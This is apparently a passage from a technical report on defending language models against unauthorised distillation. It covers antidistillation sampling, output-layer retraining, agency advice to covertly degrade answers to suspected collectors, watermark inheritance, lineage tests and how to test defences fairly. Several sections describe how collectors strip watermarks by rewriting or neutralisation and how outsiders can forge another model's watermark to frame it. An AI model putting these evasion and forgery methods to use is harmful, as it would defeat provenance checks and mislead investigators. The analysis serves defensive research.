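Δ(*v*) = ℓ(θ + η∇log *p*(*v*; θ)) − ℓ(θ).

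Here θ is the proxy's parameters, *p*(*v*; θ) is the probability it gives to *v*, and η is the size of the training step. The loss ℓ is high when the proxy does badly on the test problems, so a positive Δ(*v*) means training on *v* harms the proxy.

Doing this for every token in a vocabulary would be far too slow. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. For a small step, Δ(*v*) is proportional to the inner product of two gradients, one for the loss and one for the token's log probability. An inner product has the same value in either order, so the provider can reverse the experiment. It makes the proxy slightly worse once, then checks which tokens become more probable:

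Δ̂(*v*) = [log *p*(*v*; θ + ε*g*) − log *p*(*v*; θ)] / ε.

The gradient *g* is the direction in which the proxy's loss rises fastest, and ε is a small number, 0.0001 in the experiments. The provider stores both copies of the proxy and runs them side by side. It then draws each token with a probability proportional to

exp(log *p*ₜ(*v*) / τ + λΔ̂(*v*)),

where *p*ₜ is the teacher's own probability, τ is the temperature (higher values make the choice more random) and λ sets the strength of the defence.

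Suppose the teacher has written "Half of 100 is 50" and four words could come next. With τ = 1, the formula multiplies each word's probability by exp(λΔ̂) and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. The numbers in this table are invented, and λ is not on the scale used in the experiments.

| Next word | Δ̂ | Probability at λ = 0 | At λ = 0.5 | At λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | −0.5 | 60.0% | 43.7% | 22.7% |
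| then | 0.5 | 30.0% | 36.0% | 30.8% |
| but | 1.5 | 9.99% | 19.8% | 27.9% |
| fiber | 8.0 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 18.6% |

To choose a word, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and adds up the probabilities from the top until the total passes that number. If it draws 0.55, it writes "so" with no defence, "then" at λ = 0.5 and "but" at λ = 1. The last row shows the danger of a strong setting, which can make a nonsense word common if its Δ̂ is large enough, even though the teacher would almost never write it.

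Savani and colleagues tested the method with the same 7-billion-parameter teacher that Ma and colleagues later used. Qwen2.5-3B was the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B the student, so the defence had to work on a model from a different family than the proxy. They compared the method with raising the temperature, which also spoils the training data. Raising the temperature enough to push the student's accuracy below its level before distillation cut the teacher's accuracy to 20%. Antidistillation sampling had the same effect on the student but left the teacher's accuracy at 70%.

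The paper's sample traces make that 70% look less attractive. At a setting where the teacher's accuracy was 82.0%, its reasoning about a girl saving for a wallet was readable, apart from an unexplained reference to "Stingy Betty" at the end. At 70.8%, a trace about a painter's sales began with unrelated words, including "fiber" several times, and contained a refusal to help with sales calculations before the correct answer. At 28.4%, one trace was largely fragments of English and Chinese. These are single examples, but a customer who received the painter trace would reasonably assume the product was broken.

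Later researchers have tried to fix this. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that a defence must also keep the teacher's traces fluent and usable, so testing only the teacher's accuracy is not enough. *Hiding in Plain Sight* alters only a few influential parts of each trace, and its design accounts for the chance that the collector will notice.

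The method also requires more computing power, because both copies of the proxy have to process every token. Two passes through a 3-billion-parameter proxy add roughly 86% to the computation of a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The percentage increase would be much smaller for a large commercial model, provided that a small proxy could still predict what would harm a rival's large student.

### Retraining the output layer

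DOGe, short for Defensive Output Generation, builds the defence into the teacher. A language model's final layer converts its internal calculations into a score for each token in its vocabulary. Li and colleagues trained only this layer and left the rest of the model alone, by reducing

*L* = *L*ₐ − λ × average of KL(*P*ₜ ‖ *P*ᵢ).

*L*ₐ is the ordinary training loss, which keeps the teacher accurate. KL measures how far the teacher's word probabilities, *P*ₜ, are from each proxy student's, *P*ᵢ, and is zero when they are identical. Training increases this distance, which pushes the teacher towards wording that small models would not predict. (The paper prints a plus sign before λ, but describes maximising the distance, which requires a minus.) The KL term applies only to the reasoning, so it doesn't directly push the final answer away from the correct one.

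The training took only 100 steps of 128 examples. The table gives Li and colleagues' results for the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, after defensive training on GSM8K alone. ARC consists of science questions, and CSQA tests common sense. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | ARC | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with DOGe | +1.5 | +0.8 | −2.4 | −0.1 |
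| Llama-3.2-1B, trained on its outputs | −12.9 | −20.8 | −18.9 | −9.0 |
| Gemma-3-1b, trained on its outputs | −22.7 | −20.4 | −31.7 | −39.0 |

The defence carried over to subjects that its training had not covered, which is useful because a provider can't predict what a collector will ask. But the paper is inconsistent about what the students' losses are measured against, describing the comparison model in one place as a student distilled from the undefended teacher and in another as the student before any distillation. If the comparison is with the distilled student, the losses show how much of the benefit of distillation the defence removed. If it is with the student before distillation, they show that training on the defended text made the students worse than before, but not how much they would have gained from the undefended teacher's text.

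The strength setting, λ, has a narrow useful range. At a third of the default, the defence gave only modest protection, and at about three times the default, the accuracy of both the teacher and the student fell to near zero. Even at the default, Li and colleagues show a rare failure in which the reasoning was a meaningless mix of languages. In a typical successful case, the teacher expressed more doubt and repeated its checks. A reader might find this irritating, and the extra text would cost them more if the provider charges by the token.

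Unlike rewriting or antidistillation sampling, DOGe adds no computation when the model answers a question. Ma and colleagues object that a provider can't adjust the defense's strength without retraining. This is a minor problem, because the final layer is small enough for a provider to store several versions and use the ordinary one for trusted customers and a defensive one for suspicious accounts.

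Defences for image generators have developed similarly. Older tools such as Glaze protect artists' work by spending about two minutes calculating a separate alteration for each picture. *RAPID* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead retrains the decoder, the component that produces the final image, so protection adds no delay to the service. It reports that substitute models trained on the service's images produce worse pictures, while the service's own images stay close to normal.

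### What the methods leave unprotected

All three text methods change the reasoning and try to keep the final answer correct. This protects customers but leaves the collector with a large set of questions and correct answers. The collector can then use reinforcement learning to reward a student model for reaching those answers, letting it find its own reasoning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that such training defeats the defences. Liu and colleagues have included all three methods in an independent benchmark.

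Some valuable outputs have no reasoning to alter. In an agent's record, the tool calls and program code are the work the customer paid for, so a provider can't spoil them as training data without risking the customer's task. A grade may be a single number, and changing that number makes the grade wrong. These methods therefore work better on mathematics traces, which rivals can already get from open models, than on the long agent sessions that most need protection.

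A collector can also easily notice a large loss of accuracy in the student. Fine-tuning s1 on a thousand examples took 26 minutes, so a collector could run a similar trial on each new batch of answers and discard any batch that made the student worse. A smaller loss would be harder to detect, so the settings that produced the largest losses in these papers may not be the most useful.

### The advice to alter answers in secret

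In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI urged American AI companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation attempts. According to Help Net Security, their suggestions include limiting the depth of reasoning, reaching correct information by different routes and making the style inconsistent. Providers could also send suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. But AI safety researchers and outside evaluators should know when a provider changes its model.

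The agencies also suggested differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to outputs, and accepted that it can make a model less accurate. It seems a poor fit for this problem because it limits how much an output can reveal about any one record in the data, while a collector wants a general skill that shows up across thousands of answers.

It is unclear how much evidence the agencies want before a provider acts. The advisory's summary refers to "suspected" attempts. Help Net Security separates suspected campaigns from confirmed ones. It mentions altering responses without notice in the confirmed cases, but describes the unannounced switch to a weaker model as a response to suspicion. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the alterations are for "high-confidence" malicious requests. Depending on the standard it applies, a provider could follow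 the advice and treat few or many innocent customers badly.

According to SecureWorld, the agencies' reason for secrecy was that a collector who learns of the downgrade can avoid it. A collector who doesn't notice may waste weeks gathering and training on poor data, which sets it back more than opening new accounts would.

But the same advisory says that collectors test the quality of answers to detect countermeasures. A switch to a weaker model is easy to detect this way. Suppose the usual model solves 80% of a set of hard problems with known answers and the substitute solves 60%. A collector who sends 100 problems through the suspect account and 100 through a clean one would expect a gap of 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about six. At the prices assumed earlier, the 200 answers would cost about $8. A provider can keep the change secret only if collectors don't check, or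 if the change makes the answers less useful for training without making them less accurate.

### The customer who is wrongly suspected

An innocent customer who receives a refusal knows that something is wrong and can complain or switch to a competitor. One who unknowingly receives weaker answers may put faulty code into a product or rely on a poor analysis, and may also have a claim under consumer law. The provider also loses a way to discover its mistakes, because customers can't appeal against a decision they don't know about. SecureWorld adds that, now that the advice is public, any heavy user might reasonably wonder whether its own answers are worse than they should be.

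Exempting researchers is difficult. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that academics and other outside researchers commonly distil major companies' models as part of their work, so their traffic may look like a collector's. A provider can warn only the researchers it knows about. If it keeps a list of exempt evaluators, collectors will have a reason to try to get on it.

Tests of Claude Fable 5 show how much diverted answers can distort an evaluation. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself in *Agents' Last Exam*, a set of tasks for AI agents. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much weaker the older model is. If the diversion had been secret, the testers could not have separated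 the two groups and would have published one misleading score for Fable 5.

### Measuring the error

A provider that secretly alters answers has to check for itself whether it is altering them for ordinary customers by mistake. It can open several thousand test accounts, run heavy but ordinary workloads through them, such as overnight document processing and software testing, and count how many accounts receive altered answers. If none of 3,000 independent accounts does, the provider can be 95% confident that it alters answers for fewer than 0.1% of such customers.

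It also needs to know how much harm each mistake does. For this it can run the same prompts with and without the alteration on its own computers and have graders compare the answers without knowing which is which. Then

extra wrong answers per day = innocent accounts affected × answers per account × loss of accuracy.

In the earlier example of a million accounts, a 1% false positive rate flagged 9,990 innocent accounts. If each received 50 answers a day and the alteration lowered accuracy by five percentage points, those accounts would get almost 25,000 more wrong answers a day. Making only the style inconsistent might add no wrong answers, but the agencies' mildest suggestions, such as this one, may also do little to limit what a student model learns.

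As a further check, the provider could notify every affected customer after, say, 30 days and count how many could show that their work was legitimate. The delay would keep the changes to answers secret while a campaign is running, although collectors would learn which of their methods the provider had detected.

### What Anthropic did with Fable 5

Anthropic has already faced a version of this dispute. Its June 2026 launch post for Fable 5 said that Opus 4.8 would handle requests flagged for distillation and that users would be told each time, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. But users could not see when a separate set of safeguards acted on requests about developing leading language models. On 11 June Anthropic announced that these flagged requests would also fall back visibly, and apologised for making "the wrong trade-off", WinBuzzer (2026) reported.

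WinBuzzer says the change covers suspected distillation requests, but Anthropic's announcement refers to "frontier LLM development", so it isn't clear that Anthropic ever secretly altered answers to suspected collectors. Anthropic did admit to hiding a safeguard from people whose requests triggered it, and it reversed that decision three months before the American agencies recommended secrecy.

Visible treatment can also cause problems. Heloir Yan notes in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the automatic switch to Opus 4.8 applies in Anthropic's own app. Through the API, a developer receives a refusal that names the classifier responsible but is marked as a successful response, so software that doesn't check for refusals may carry on without an answer. On its help page, Anthropic describes its blocks, which cover some work on developing leading models, as "intentionally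 broad" and warns that files, search results and stored memory can trigger one even when the customer's own message would not.

No major provider appears to have said publicly that it follows the agencies' advice on covert alteration, or to have published how often such alteration would wrongly affect honest customers. A provider that followed the advice would have an obvious reason to keep that secret, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence that no provider follows it.

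## Marking answers to trace a copied model

If a collector gets useful answers despite these measures, the provider may still be able to show later that a rival trained on them. To make this possible, the provider adds an output watermark, a statistical pattern in the generated text that a detector with the right key can find. A student model trained on enough marked text reproduces some of the pattern in its own text. Researchers call this effect "radioactivity".

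A watermark gives the provider only evidence of copying, which it can use to decide which customers to refuse or to support a legal claim. It does not stop the copying or make the copy worse. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one student model entirely on marked answers and another on unmarked ones. The first averaged 15.7 across four tests and the second averaged 15.8.

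### Placing the mark

The best-known text watermark is the green list, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023. The provider's software applies it each time the model chooses a token:

1. The software takes the last few tokens of the text, called the window, and combines them with a secret key to produce a number.
2. A random number generator that starts from this number splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
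3. The software adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's score for every green token. This multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ.
4. The model draws its next token from the adjusted probabilities. The window then moves along by one token, which produces a new pair of lists.

If δ = 2, the odds of a green word rise by a factor of about 7.4. If "big" and "large" are equally likely and only "big" is green, the probability of "big" rises from 50% to 88%. A reader won't notice, because either word fits.

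Predictable text is harder to mark. If the model gives a red token, such as a closing bracket in a program, a 99% probability and green tokens share the remaining 1%, the watermark lowers the bracket's probability to 93%. The mark at that position is weak, and the risk of a wrong token rises from 1% to 7%. Code and tool calls therefore carry a weaker mark than prose or lose more quality because of it. A grade that is a single number can carry almost no mark.

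### Counting green tokens

The detector uses the key to recreate the lists and counts how many tokens are green. It doesn't need the teacher model. In unmarked text about a share γ of the tokens will be green by chance, so the detector calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of tokens and g the number of green ones. The result is the excess of green tokens, measured in standard deviations.

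If γ = 0.5 and 120 of a text's 200 tokens are green, chance would give 100, so z = 20 / √50 ≈ 2.8. About one unmarked text in 430 would score at least that high. This probability, called the p-value, is too large to support an accusation, because a provider that checked 1,000 unmarked texts would expect two or three such scores.

An inherited mark is much fainter, but the provider can collect far more text from a model than from a single document. If 51% of 100,000 tokens from a student are green, then z = 1,000 / √25,000 ≈ 6.3. The chance of a score this high without a watermark is about one in eight billion.

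The table shows how much text a provider needs, with γ = 0.5, to expect a p-value of one in 100,000. With those amounts, a test of a student model has only about an even chance of reaching that threshold, so a careful tester would collect more.

| Share of the student's tokens that are green | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 450 |
| 55% | 1,800 |
| 51% | 45,000 |
| 50.1% | 4.5 million |

When the trace is ten times fainter, the provider needs a hundred times as much text. Small errors in the test also matter more. If a model that was never trained on the marked answers happens to use words on the green list 50.1% of the time, 4.5 million tokens will make it look like a copy.

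### Why the tester must remove repeated text

The formula assumes that each token is an independent trial, like a coin toss. Repetition breaks this assumption because the same window always produces the same green list, so a phrase that scores well once will score equally well every time the model writes it.

Suppose an unmarked model produces 1,000 different combinations of window and token, and 530 of them are green. Then z is 1.9, which is unremarkable. If the model repeats each combination 100 times, the detector counts 53,000 green tokens out of 100,000, and z rises to 19. The result now looks overwhelming, but the repeats add no new evidence, so the tester should count each combination only once.

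Sander and colleagues found that this was not enough. They had prompted their students with marked text, and a model naturally repeats phrases from a question when answering it, so the detector found the teacher's mark in words the student had only copied from the prompt. For students that had never trained on marked text, the average p-value was below 10⁻³⁰ when the team could see only the students' answers. Once the team also excluded windows that had appeared in the prompt, it rose to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

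### How much of the mark a student inherits

For their main experiment, Sander and colleagues used Llama-2-chat-7B to generate 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens. They made a quarter of the vocabulary green, set δ to 3 and used a window of two tokens. They then fine-tuned Llama-1-7B on mixtures with 0% to 100% of the examples marked.

Running the detector on the student's ordinary text works badly because the student can only have learned to prefer green tokens after windows it saw in training, and most windows in its ordinary text are new. The tester therefore has to test the student on familiar windows. If the student's weights are public, the tester feeds marked text through it and records which token it predicts at each position. If the student is available only as a service, the tester sends it questions similar to those in the training data and scores only the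 windows that are common in the teacher's marked text.

The results depended on the tester's access to the student model and knowledge of its training data. Each table cell gives the p-value and the share of the training data that was marked in that test.

| What the tester knows | Student's weights are public | Student is available only as a service |
|---|---|---|
| The marked text the student trained on | Below 10⁻³⁰ at a 1% share | Below 10⁻¹⁰ at a 1% share |
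| Only similar marked text | Below 10⁻⁵ at a 5% share | Below 10⁻⁵ at about a 10% share |

The bottom row is more realistic, because a provider rarely knows which of its answers a rival used. But partial knowledge makes the test much stronger. With public weights and a 5% marked share, the p-value averaged about 10⁻⁶ when 0.1% of the text used in the test had been in the student's training data, and fell below 10⁻³⁰ when 10% had been. Query monitoring can help provide this knowledge, because a provider that has linked a group of accounts can test with those accounts' answers alone.

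Window size matters even more. In a separate test on students trained entirely on marked text and available only as a service, the average p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with a one-token window, 10⁻¹⁰ with two tokens and only 10⁻¹·⁴ (about 0.04) with four. Short windows recur more often, so the student has more chances to learn each list. Window size made little difference to detecting the mark in the teacher's own text, so a watermark that works well there could still be nearly useless for tracing students.

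The strength of the evidence also depends on which language or subject the tester checks. For a student trained on marked English text, the p-value was below 10⁻⁵⁰ in English but between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² in four other languages. Sander and colleagues suggest testing several languages or subjects and combining the p-values with Fisher's method, a standard formula for pooling separate tests. This avoids the common error of testing many subjects and reporting only the most incriminating result.

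### Small collections

Fourteen million tokens is a lot of text for fine-tuning a student, and a rival can gain from much less. Liu and colleagues' benchmark gave collectors only 1,000 answers from Qwen2.5-72B, each at most 1,536 tokens long. Liu and colleagues used these answers to train a model about a tenth the size of Qwen2.5-72B. They then applied Sander and colleagues' test to students trained on marked answers and to otherwise identical students trained on unmarked ones. The table gives the p-values.

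| How the student learned | Unmarked answers | Marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct imitation of the answers | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Learning to prefer the teacher's answers to its own | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Imitation, with generated and follow-up questions | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

The watermark made no useful difference in any row. This does not contradict the earlier experiment, because the benchmark used a four-token context, a weaker mark and at most a ninth as much text. But those conditions fairly approximate a small, careful collection of answers.

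The bottom row should worry anyone who plans to rely on such a test. The student that never saw a marked answer scored practically the same as the one that did. Both had in fact learned from the teacher, but the detector was responding to something other than the watermark. Without the unmarked student for comparison, a provider that saw the p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ would think it had caught a copy with odds of 40 million to one. Liu and colleagues do not explain what the detector was responding to, but treating dependent tokens as independent could produce this result.

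### Marks designed to be inherited

Most watermarks were designed to identify machine-written text, so any trace they leave in a student model is a by-product. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026), by Yixuan Even Xu and colleagues, presents a method designed to leave that trace. It uses the proxy student from antidistillation sampling to find the tokens from which a student would most readily learn the mark, rather than tokens that would harm the proxy. The provider can then alter fewer words for the same effect.

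Xu and colleagues used different models as teacher, proxy and student, and varied the strength of both their method and an ordinary green list. They report that their method gave a better trade-off between the quality of the teacher's text and the strength of the trace, whether or not the student's weights were public. Liu and colleagues could not reproduce a useful trace with 1,000 answers. Two of their three students showed no signal, and the third had a p-value of 0.88. The method may need more text, or a proxy that better resembles the student.

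Reasoning traces are long, so they can hold more of a watermark than short answers can. In *TextSeal* (2026), a teacher model wrote 5,000 traces with each of three watermarks, including SynthID, Google's watermark for generated text. The researchers removed traces that failed their quality checks and problems that the student model could already solve, as a competent collector would. After fine-tuning on the rest, the student showed clear signs of all three watermarks, though the test required access to its weights. This experiment may have succeeded where the benchmark failed because it used five times as many answers, and longer ones.

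Peizhuo Lv and colleagues designed another watermark, ReasMark (2026), specifically to attribute reasoning after distillation. Ma and colleagues found that their trace rewriter can also watermark the reasoning, and they report detecting the mark reliably with "essentially no false alarms". That would be valuable, but the result comes from their own tests, and the unmarked student in the benchmark shows why someone else should check it.

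### How a trace gets lost

Inherited marks fade when a developer keeps training the student. Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student again on text written by people, after 10% of its earlier training data had been marked. The p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence. But a fainter trace might not have survived, and commercial models go through many rounds of training. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), by Chenchen Gu and colleagues, found that students that had learned to produce a watermark could lose it after fine-tuning on normal text.

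A collector can also remove the mark on purpose. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), by Leyi Pan and colleagues, studied rewriting the answers before training and neutralising the mark when the trained student generates text. Rewriting aimed at the particular watermark removed the inherited trace completely, though rewriting can lower the student's quality somewhat. Neutralisation also removed the trace completely, while preserving what the student had learned and needing little extra computation. A watermark will therefore mainly catch collectors who don't know about it or don't bother to remove it.

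A negative test is therefore weak evidence of innocence. The developer may never have used the teacher's answers, but it may also have used too few to leave a detectable trace, overwritten the trace with later training, or deliberately removed it.

### Testing lineage without a mark

A lineage test compares two models' answers to chosen prompts to judge whether one model derives from the other. It doesn't require the provider to alter its text, so the provider can also test student models trained on answers it gave before it had a watermark.

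DuFFin is a detailed example. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DuFFin*, combine two comparisons. The tester sends both models a secret set of prompts about safety, common sense and mathematics. A small trained program turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the tester averages how closely the two models' lists match. The tester also asks both models multiple-choice questions from subjects such as law, chemistry and economics, and counts how often they choose different options. The overall distance is

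d = αd₁ + βd₂,

where d₁ is the average similarity of the written answers with its sign reversed, d₂ is the distance between the multiple-choice answers, and α and β set their weights. A small d suggests a common origin. Models that share an origin tend to make the same mistakes, so wrong answers are particularly informative. About 20 questions in each of 14 subjects worked best.

Yan and colleagues tested DuFFin on modified versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models published online. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a model derived from the original looks closer to it than an unrelated model does. A perfect test scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. DuFFin scored at least 0.99 for every model family, but its score fell to 0.90 for Llama and Mistral when another model paraphrased the questions and answers.

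These results are impressive, but they solve a different problem from tracing distillation. Developers made every derived model in the main test by fine-tuning or compressing the protected model's weights, whereas a distilled student has its own weights. Yan and colleagues report success on a distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, but they counted it as a copy of Qwen2.5-14B, which supplied its starting weights, while its teacher was DeepSeek-R1. The test correctly identified the base model, but a provider whose answers a rival collected needs to identify the teacher, and this test could lead it to the wrong company.

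Liu and colleagues used 508 questions to test the multiple-choice part of DuFFin on real student models distilled from Qwen2.5-72B. The table shows how often each model chose the same option as the teacher, Qwen2.5-72B.

| Model | Trained on the teacher's answers in this test? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | No | 54.7% |
| Student using generated and follow-up questions | Yes | 46.7% |
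| Mistral-7B-Instruct | No | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the students' base model | No | 27.8% |
| Student trained on preferences | Yes | 25.4% |
| Student trained by direct imitation | Yes | 25.2% |

The AUC was 0.167, much worse than guessing. In only two of the twelve pairings of a student with a control did the student look closer to the teacher. The comparison is a little unfair, because three of the four controls came from the teacher's developer and probably shared some of its training data. But Mistral, the control from another developer, still agreed with the teacher more often than two of the three students did. Those two students also agreed with the teacher slightly less often than their base model did, so training on the thousand answers had evidently not made their choices more like the teacher's.

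A model that calls itself Claude, as Kimi K3 did, provides a cruder kind of lineage evidence, which its developer can easily remove.

### What the provider has to prepare

The provider has to do most of the work before anyone suspects a rival of copying its model. It has to watermark its answers while the collector is gathering them, and be able to prove years later which key it used.

The key needs the same protection as a password. Someone who steals it can check whether they have removed the mark, or write text that appears to come from the provider. The provider should give few employees access and record every use. It should change keys from time to time and keep the old ones, since a student model may have been trained on answers from several periods.

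A few keys for broad groups, such as the public app, the API and each large reseller, are more practical than a separate key for each customer. A provider could also use a temporary key for one group of suspected accounts. Separate customer keys would let an inherited mark identify the account, but they fail when collectors spread their work across many accounts. In Anthropic's February accusation, the average account had about 670 exchanges, too few to leave a separate trace. Testing many keys also produces more accidental matches. With 24,000 keys and a threshold of one in 100,000 for each, the chance of at least one false match is about 21%. To keep the overall risk at one in 100,000, a match on any key would need a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which takes roughly twice as much text.

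Logs of marked answers make the test stronger, since even partial knowledge of those answers helps, but storing them means keeping customers' conversations. For each answer, the provider should at least record the date, the model, and the watermark's key and settings. It can keep the full text only for accounts it has reason to suspect.

Querying the suspect model costs little. When Sander and colleagues had only a student's answers, they generated about 1.5 million tokens, which would cost $30 at the price assumed earlier. If the weights are published, the provider can run the stronger test, and the developer can't change the provider's copy. A developer that offers its model only as a service can refuse to sell to the provider, filter the answers or replace the model before the test. The provider should therefore save every answer with its date and have an independent laboratory repeat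 the test.

Control models show what score to expect from a model that was not trained on marked answers. The most useful control is the suspect model's own base model, if it is public, fine-tuned on a comparable set of unmarked text. The tester should also include several models that other companies released at about the same time. The tester can also repeat the test with 1,000 random keys. If many of them score at least as high as the real key, the detector is responding to the model's general writing patterns and not to the mark.

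### When the evidence points at the wrong company

Even a perfectly accurate watermark test shows only that the teacher's text influenced the student, not who collected that text or whether anyone broke the provider's terms. Customers publish AI-written articles, programs and conversations, and a developer that uses the public web as training data will train on some of them. Sander and colleagues note that people paid to write training examples sometimes have ChatGPT write them. A developer can also buy a dataset without knowing where it came from, or train on the outputs of another company's student model that had inherited the watermark.

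The provider can narrow down these explanations but will rarely rule them out. If web text were the source, other models trained on the same web should show a similar trace, so a much stronger mark in one model needs another explanation. A temporary key gives better evidence, because if the provider used it for only three weeks and 200 linked accounts, finding its mark in a rival's model makes those accounts the likely source. The rival could still have bought the accounts' logs from a reseller, which would greatly affect who is liable.

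Mixed training data makes attribution even harder. A developer may train a student model on answers from several teacher models, some used with permission. A watermark can show that one teacher contributed, but the strength of the trace doesn't measure how much the student gained. Repetitive customer-service text might leave a stronger trace than a few thousand excellent proofs, so the p-value is a poor basis for calculating damages.

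Testing more models also raises the chance of a false match. A provider that tests 100,000 models from a public repository at a false-positive threshold of one in 100,000 should expect one false match, even if the test works perfectly. It should therefore retest any model that matches, using fresh text.

The accuser may also be dishonest. A company that can choose its key after seeing a rival's model can try 100,000 keys and report the best result, which will have a p-value of about 10⁻⁵ by luck alone. In a lineage test, it can pick the probes on which the two models happen to agree. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026) list unforgeability among five properties that ownership evidence needs in *Hey, That's My Model!*, and they use cryptography to make their fingerprints hard to fake.

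Providers can do something similar with watermarks. Before a suspect model comes out, the provider puts its keys, probes and planned thresholds in a file and computes the file's hash, a short code that is practically unique to that file. It publishes the hash or deposits it with a neutral party. When the provider later reveals the file, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nothing in the file was changed.

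Outsiders can still forge a watermark. Gu and colleagues showed that a model can learn to write text with another model's watermark, and warned that someone could use this to blame the original model for harmful text. A saboteur could also frame an innocent developer for copying by placing forged text in a public dataset that the developer might train on. A provider should therefore look for matching evidence in its account records before publicly accusing anyone.

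### The European duty to mark AI-generated content

A provider may have to mark its answers anyway. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Exceptions include tools that only help with standard editing. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but a 2026 amendment appears to give systems on the market before then until 2 December 2026.

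The law is meant to ensure people know that a machine produced what they are reading or watching. It does not govern whether someone may train on the output, and complying with it does not in itself give a provider evidence against a rival. The Act also does not require a statistical watermark. A provider could comply partly by attaching signed metadata to a file, but a collector who copies the text loses the metadata.

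One statistical watermark could both meet the EU duty to mark machine-written text and trace a copied model. Sander and colleagues describe tracing as a side effect of a watermark meant for detecting machine-written text, and theirs was detectable in about 100 tokens with a p-value of 10⁻⁶. The provider would have to choose a short window, though, because a four-token window leaves almost no trace in a student model, even though it serves the EU duty just as well.

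The harder conflict is over who can run the detector. A transparency mark is most useful if journalists, schools and online platforms can check for it, but a collector could use the same detector to confirm that rewriting had removed the mark from its training set. The provider could run the detector as a service and limit the number of checks, which would slow a collector but not stop it. It is safer to use two marks, one that outsiders can check and one with a secret key for tracing, provided the two together don't noticeably damage the text.

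If a student model inherits its teacher's watermark, the detector will correctly flag the student's text as AI-generated but attribute it to the wrong model. This doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether a machine was involved. But a provider that uses the same detector to identify a document's source could be held responsible for text that a rival's model wrote.

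## Testing the technical defences before relying on them

Most results so far come from the defences' inventors, who also chose the models, the questions and the collector. A provider should not rely on a defence until someone has tested it on the provider's own models, against a collector who tries to get around it. Several 2026 studies show how much the result depends on the experiment's setup.

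### Setting up a fair test

The tester compares students that differ only in whether the defence was on when the teacher answered.

1. Choose the teacher, the student's starting model, the questions and the number of queries, and keep them fixed. Score the starting model before any training.
2. Collect the teacher's answers to the same questions with the defence off and with it on.
3. Train fresh students on each set with identical settings. Repeat the training several times with different random seeds, and score every student on new questions.
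4. Measure what honest customers lose in accuracy, readability and speed.
5. Run any detector on innocent accounts, or on students that never saw a marked answer, to find its false positive rate.
6. Repeat everything with an adaptive collector, who knows that a defence exists and changes behaviour in response.

For a defence that alters answers, the main result is

share of the benefit blocked = (s₁ − s₂) / (s₁ − s₀),

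where s₀ is the student's score before training, s₁ its score after training on unprotected answers and s₂ its score after training on protected ones. If these are 40%, 60% and 50%, the defence blocked half the benefit. A result above 100% means that the protected answers made the student worse than before. That is no better for the provider than 100%, because the collector can go back to the starting model.

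### Checking that there is a benefit to block

The formula is meaningless unless s₁ is clearly higher than s₀, and the broadest test of altered answers is weakest on this point. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine configurations: three strengths of paraphrasing, three rates of deliberately wrong answers, two length limits, and the removal of everything except the final answer. The teacher, Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off, answered 10,000 questions, and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the results.

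The table shows the strongest configuration of each kind. HumanEval+ tests programming, and MT-Bench scores conversation from 1 to 10. The last column shows the accuracy of the altered answers a customer would receive.

| Answers used for training | Student, MATH-500 | Student, HumanEval+ | Student, MT-Bench | Customer, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.4% | 94.5% | 8.04 | n/a |
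| Unaltered | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Completely paraphrased | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72.2% |
| 30% deliberately wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60.0% |
| Cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68.2% |
| Final answer only | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

Jiang concluded that defences of this kind are generally insufficient, because most student models did about as well with a defence as without one. But the student trained on unaltered answers was no better at mathematics or programming than the starting model, so there was no improvement for a defence to prevent. These scores therefore don't show that paraphrasing or shortening answers would fail against a collector whose model could improve by training on the unaltered ones.

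Chance could also explain most of the differences. With 500 mathematics problems, the gap between two students' scores has a standard error of about three points, and Jiang trained only one student per configuration.

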